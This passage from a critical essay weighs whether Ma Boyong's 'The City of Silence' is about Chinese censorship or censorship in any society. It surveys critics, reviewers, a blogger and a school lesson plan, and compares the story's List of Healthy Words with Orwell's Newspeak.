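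That observation indirectly supports reading the story as being about China. If Chinese editors and officials took stories about censorship to be about the world in general, writers would have less reason to avoid the subject. But Imbach thinks censorship only partly explains why China has so little cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction most concerned with computer networks. The main reason, she thinks, is that these networks no longer seem new or exciting to writers anywhere.

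In the book's introduction, she also makes a complaint much like Liu's. She writes that surveillance and censorship have probably had more attention than any other topic in digital China, and she borrows the scholar Wang Jing's phrase about a "fixation with Chinese censors". She thinks this fixation hides the companies, fans and ordinary users who also shape what happens online. Her criticism of research on the Chinese internet is fair, but it gives no reason to doubt that a story in which censors delete the whole language is about censors.

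### A lesson plan

The China reading has also reached American schools. The University of Southern California hosts *Science Fiction in Literature*, a lesson plan by Anthony Rodriguez for grades 9 to 12. Rodriguez starts from the broad question of what makes someone or something a person, and first asks students what happens to individual freedom when people lose control of technology. China comes up at the end, when students write a 1,200-word essay comparing Ma's vision of the future with Orwell's and explaining how "the evolution of the Chinese political landscape" influenced the author's point of view.

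Rodriguez asks how it influenced Ma, which assumes that it did, so a student who thinks the story is about any society has to dispute the question. Such a student could use a fact from the plan's own summary, that Ma won the People's Literature Prize, one of China's highest honours in the arts, in 2010. A writer whom the authorities considered a dissident would hardly have received it. The prize is little evidence of what he meant in 2005, but it counts against Richardson's suggestion of dissent.

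For background, students read the pages about Ma's life printed before the story, a letter by Orwell on why he wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and a reprint of Ash's 2018 review. Rodriguez does not assign Liu's introduction to the anthology, so his students read Liu's caution only as paraphrased by Ash, who disagrees with it two sentences later.

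## Critics who read the story as being about any society, and the comparison with Orwell

Jonathan Clements makes the fullest case that the story concerns censorship and surveillance in any society, in his entry on Ma in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He thinks the dust storms in Ma's New York imply that the city is really Beijing, but he doesn't conclude that the story is only about China. Unlike the readers Liu complained about, who know China only from the news, Clements has written many books on Asian history, according to the encyclopedia, as well as its entries on science fiction in China and Japan.

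### The case for the general reading

Clements writes that it could be "orientalist and overly hopeful" to describe much of Ma's satire as aimed specifically at the People's Republic. An orientalist reader assumes that tyranny comes naturally to Asian countries. By "overly hopeful" he probably means believing that nothing similar could happen at home, because he ends by saying that Ma's nightmare "need not, should not, be confined solely to China". His evidence supports the claim that the text need not be read as being only about China, but not the advice that readers should not read it that way.

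That evidence is a list of features that he thinks would suit a dystopia about any developed nation. Some fit better than others.

He starts with "net-nannies", filters like those parents use to limit what children can see online. These are familiar everywhere, and so is some of what the Capital's filters let through. Arvardan's entertainment link offers only Solitaire and Minesweeper, two games that office workers around the world once had on their computers. The people evading the filter are harder to imagine in just any country, since one of their disguised spellings uses a Chinese character.

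Browsers in the story also open only approved sites. This is stricter than China's Great Firewall, which leaves some foreign sites open. But as far as people in the Capital know, the web stops at the State's borders, which is much more like China than like Britain or the United States.

Clements also mentions discussion boards that screen people's ideology before admitting them. A private forum in any country can vet its members, but Arvardan has to apply to the government, and he makes the appointment by talking to an electronic voice on the phone.

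The deserted streets are his best example. The narrator gives two reasons for them: people can do most chores on the Web, and the authorities discourage outdoor activities because physical contact leads to things that are "difficult to control". The first reason could apply in any rich country.

Gillian McMahon's student essay, *Ma Boyong's "The City of Silence" and Pandemic Life at Boston University* (2022), compares Arvardan's isolation with her first year of college under Covid restrictions and never mentions China. Clements took the Capital's leaden November sky as a clue that the city is Beijing, but it reminds McMahon of New England in March 2020. She mentions the list of healthy words only once, and her instructor, Michele Martinez, notes the large difference between lockdown and life in a surveillance state. The essay is good evidence that Arvardan's loneliness is universal, which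 few critics would dispute, but it barely addresses the censorship.

Rodriguez's lesson plan quotes a line from the story that counts against Clements's reading. It says that technology is neutral, but that its progress will make a free world freer and a totalitarian world "ever more repressive". If Ma believed this, he thought the same inventions would make a democracy less like the Capital of the State. Readers can reject the idea, and Arvardan's memories of open argument online suggest that a freer society can lose its freedom. Still, the line suggests that Ma had a particular kind of state in mind, if not a particular country.

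### A reviewer and a blogger

The Scottish novelist Jack Deighton made a shorter case in his 2017 review of *Invisible Planets* for the magazine Interzone. He grants that the story might reflect Chinese experience, but thinks its explicit reference to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and an implicit one to Ray Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451*, "implies a wider relevance". He doesn't identify the implicit reference, but he may have been thinking of the people in Bradbury's novel who memorise books because the state burns them, much as Duras keeps Orwell's novel in his head.

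Clements also mentions Bradbury, along with Yevgeny Zamyatin, the Russian author of the dystopian novel *We*. He sees traces of both in Arvardan's search for company and for a low-tech way to revive conversation. Bradbury was writing about America, while Zamyatin wrote *We* in Soviet Russia, where the censors kept it out of print.

Deighton acknowledges national differences elsewhere in the same review, saying that Russian literature feels very different from literature in English and that he once set out to write a novel that could only have come from a Scottish background. But he bases his argument about Ma entirely on the literary references, and a writer can borrow from foreign books to describe his own country.

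In a December 2025 post, the blogger behind Lunar Flaneur calls Liu's advice "disingenuous", comparing it to putting a story about a mass shooting in an American anthology and telling readers not to think about gun violence. The blogger concedes that Liu probably meant only that the stories are not exclusively about China. "The City of Silence" reminds the blogger of the Chinese government's control of the internet, but also of age verification in Britain and America, which the blogger considers an excuse to restrict anonymity. Another parallel is people writing "unalive" because some websites hide posts containing "dead" or "killed".

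Both comparisons match details in the story. Everyone in the Capital has a username issued by the government, and "unalive" is the kind of substitute that citizens invented when the state still used a blocklist. However, the internet the blogger describes is closer to that earlier period than to the Capital's present. Companies run most of these filters, and the penalty is usually that fewer people see the post. In the Capital now, a Listener calls the police if its wearer says too many forbidden words.

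Ma can't have been thinking of any of this in 2005, and one blogger's response doesn't show how common such reactions are. But the blogger mentions China and the West in the same sentence and sees no need to choose between them.

### What Ma takes from Orwell

Much of the plot comes from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Braggoscope's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (2022), a guide to a BBC radio discussion of the novel, calls Orwell's Winston Smith, who works at the Ministry of Truth, "a rewriter of history". Winston and Arvardan each work for a system they dislike, have a colleague who vanishes, and find some freedom in a private room with a woman whom the state later takes and changes.

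The Talking Club's conversations about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are the cleverest part of Ma's borrowing from Orwell. In the novel, Winston reads aloud to Julia from a forbidden book that explains how the Party rules. Soon afterwards they hear a third voice from a telescreen, a two-way television, hidden behind a picture in their room. In Ma's story, the forbidden book is *Nineteen Eighty-Four* itself, and Duras stops his retelling at that voice. Readers of the novel know that the police come next, but the club members treat the voice as a cliffhanger, even though they have just learned that a room can seem safe when it isn't.

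Black Gate's reviewer, Silver, thinks Ma did not need *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to make his point, although he agrees that the novel's reputation strengthens the warning. But Ma never shows the club's arrest, so the story relies on Orwell's arrest scene instead. That scene also lets Ma show how much technology has changed. Winston could have found the telescreen by looking behind the picture, but the active Listener works from down the street, so there is nothing in the room to find.

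Ma is also slightly kinder than Orwell. Winston and Julia betray each other under pressure, but Arvardan's friends may have protected him.

### Newspeak and the List of Healthy Words

Several critics compare the List with Newspeak. Both shrink, but they work differently.

The Party designs Newspeak to make disloyal thoughts impossible. Its linguists remove words and strip unwanted meanings from those that remain. Orwell's appendix gives the example of "free". People can still say that a dog is free from lice, but they can no longer use the word for political freedom. The Party expects that people who grow up with Newspeak will eventually be unable to form that idea.

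The authorities in Ma's story can't separate a word's meanings as Newspeak does. To stop people using "free" as a code, they would also have to ban it from harmless sentences such as "This dog is free from lice."

This difference explains why the two languages end so differently. Newspeak, once finished, would still be a working language in which people could praise the Party and give orders, while the List ends up empty. The Party also has a long-term plan, and expects Newspeak to replace ordinary English by about 2050. In the Capital, where it is 2046, the authorities mostly seem to react to the latest trick. At one point Arvardan knows it is Sunday because seven words have been deleted. (Deighton, in some quibbles that he added when he posted his review online, objects that this works only if he started on a Sunday.)

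Thought also survives longer in Ma's story than in Orwell's novel. Arvardan learns to censor himself, but nobody has tried to change his beliefs, and in the last scene he can still think the rebellious thoughts that Newspeak was meant to prevent.

The reading guide on the Tor/Forge Blog includes the question of whether Ma's State differs from Big Brother in philosophy as well as technology. It seems to. Orwell's Party wants people to believe in it, whereas Ma's authorities only require that they say nothing wrong. This gives some support to reading the story as being about any society, because a government with almost any ideology, or a company, could filter speech this way. The description fits Chinese social media equally well.

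### How good critics think it is

Publishers Weekly reviewed *Invisible Planets* in August 2016, before publication, and called it a "stellar anthology". The reviewer places Ma's story in "an Orwellian future" under a totalitarian government and names no country. The review praises the book as a whole, but its sentence on Ma's story only describes it.

Silver calls the story itself "surprisingly subversive" and powerful, and he admires how Ma builds a society in which people have accepted repression. He is surprised partly that the story came out of China at all, so he assumes that a Chinese writer who attacks censorship means censorship in China.

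The magazine *That's* published the harshest review. It singles out "The City of Silence" as the story in which the anthology's weaknesses are "most embarrassingly apparent" and calls it a "pale imitation" of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The reviewer mainly complains that Ma's authorities, unlike Orwell's Thought Police, don't understand human nature. They keep cutting the list of permitted words and allow no outlet for emotion, yet nearly everyone obeys.

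The reviewer's criticism is only partly fair. Ma's people do resist for a while, and the Talking Club gives its members an outlet. The authorities may also not need to understand anyone, because their machines can detect a forbidden word whatever the speaker feels. Controlling people without understanding them is one of Ma's real departures from Orwell, but the reviewer treats it as a failure to copy him properly. Readers can still reasonably wonder why people who can say so little stay so calm.

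The other complaints, about craft, are harder to answer. The reviewer finds the explanations long and awkwardly placed, and the distilled water that nauseates Arvardan a flat metaphor for totalitarian life. Deighton makes a related criticism, that Ma presents some things from our frame of reference rather than the story's. He gives no example, but one might be the narrator's remark, which nobody in 2046 would need to hear, that people no longer have to go out for daily necessities as they did in "the primitive past".

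The *That's* reviewer also dislikes the characters, especially Artemis, describing her as "just as beautiful as she is emotionally unavailable". The reviewer sees the same problem across the anthology, where pale, doe-eyed girls tend to die poignantly or remain out of reach. Artemis does more than this suggests, since she runs the club and takes the risk of hosting it in her home. But the story follows Arvardan throughout, and she matters most in the last scene, where she shows how much he has lost.

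### What the debt to Orwell proves

Deighton's inference from Orwell to a wider relevance is weakened by the fact that people also use Orwell to talk about China specifically. In Electric Literature's *Is the China Dream Really an Orwellian Nightmare?*, the Chinese novelist Ma Jian lists Big Brother, Doublethink, Newspeak and the erasure of the past, and calls them "the reality of China today". Engelsberg Ideas' *Kafka goes to China* similarly notes that commentators often apply "Kafkaesque" and "Orwellian" to places under Communist rule, but also to others. A Chinese writer's homage to Orwell can therefore support reading the story as being about China or about any society.

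Orwell's choice of setting is a better argument for reading the story as being about any society. He drew heavily on Stalin's Soviet Union but set his novel in London, and he explained in 1949 that he had chosen Britain to show that totalitarianism could win anywhere. The magazine version of "The City of Silence" looks like the same device, with New York in place of London. That version already had Orwell's effect if Ma wanted it, but he and Liu took New York out when they revised the story for readers in English, though they did not replace it with Beijing.
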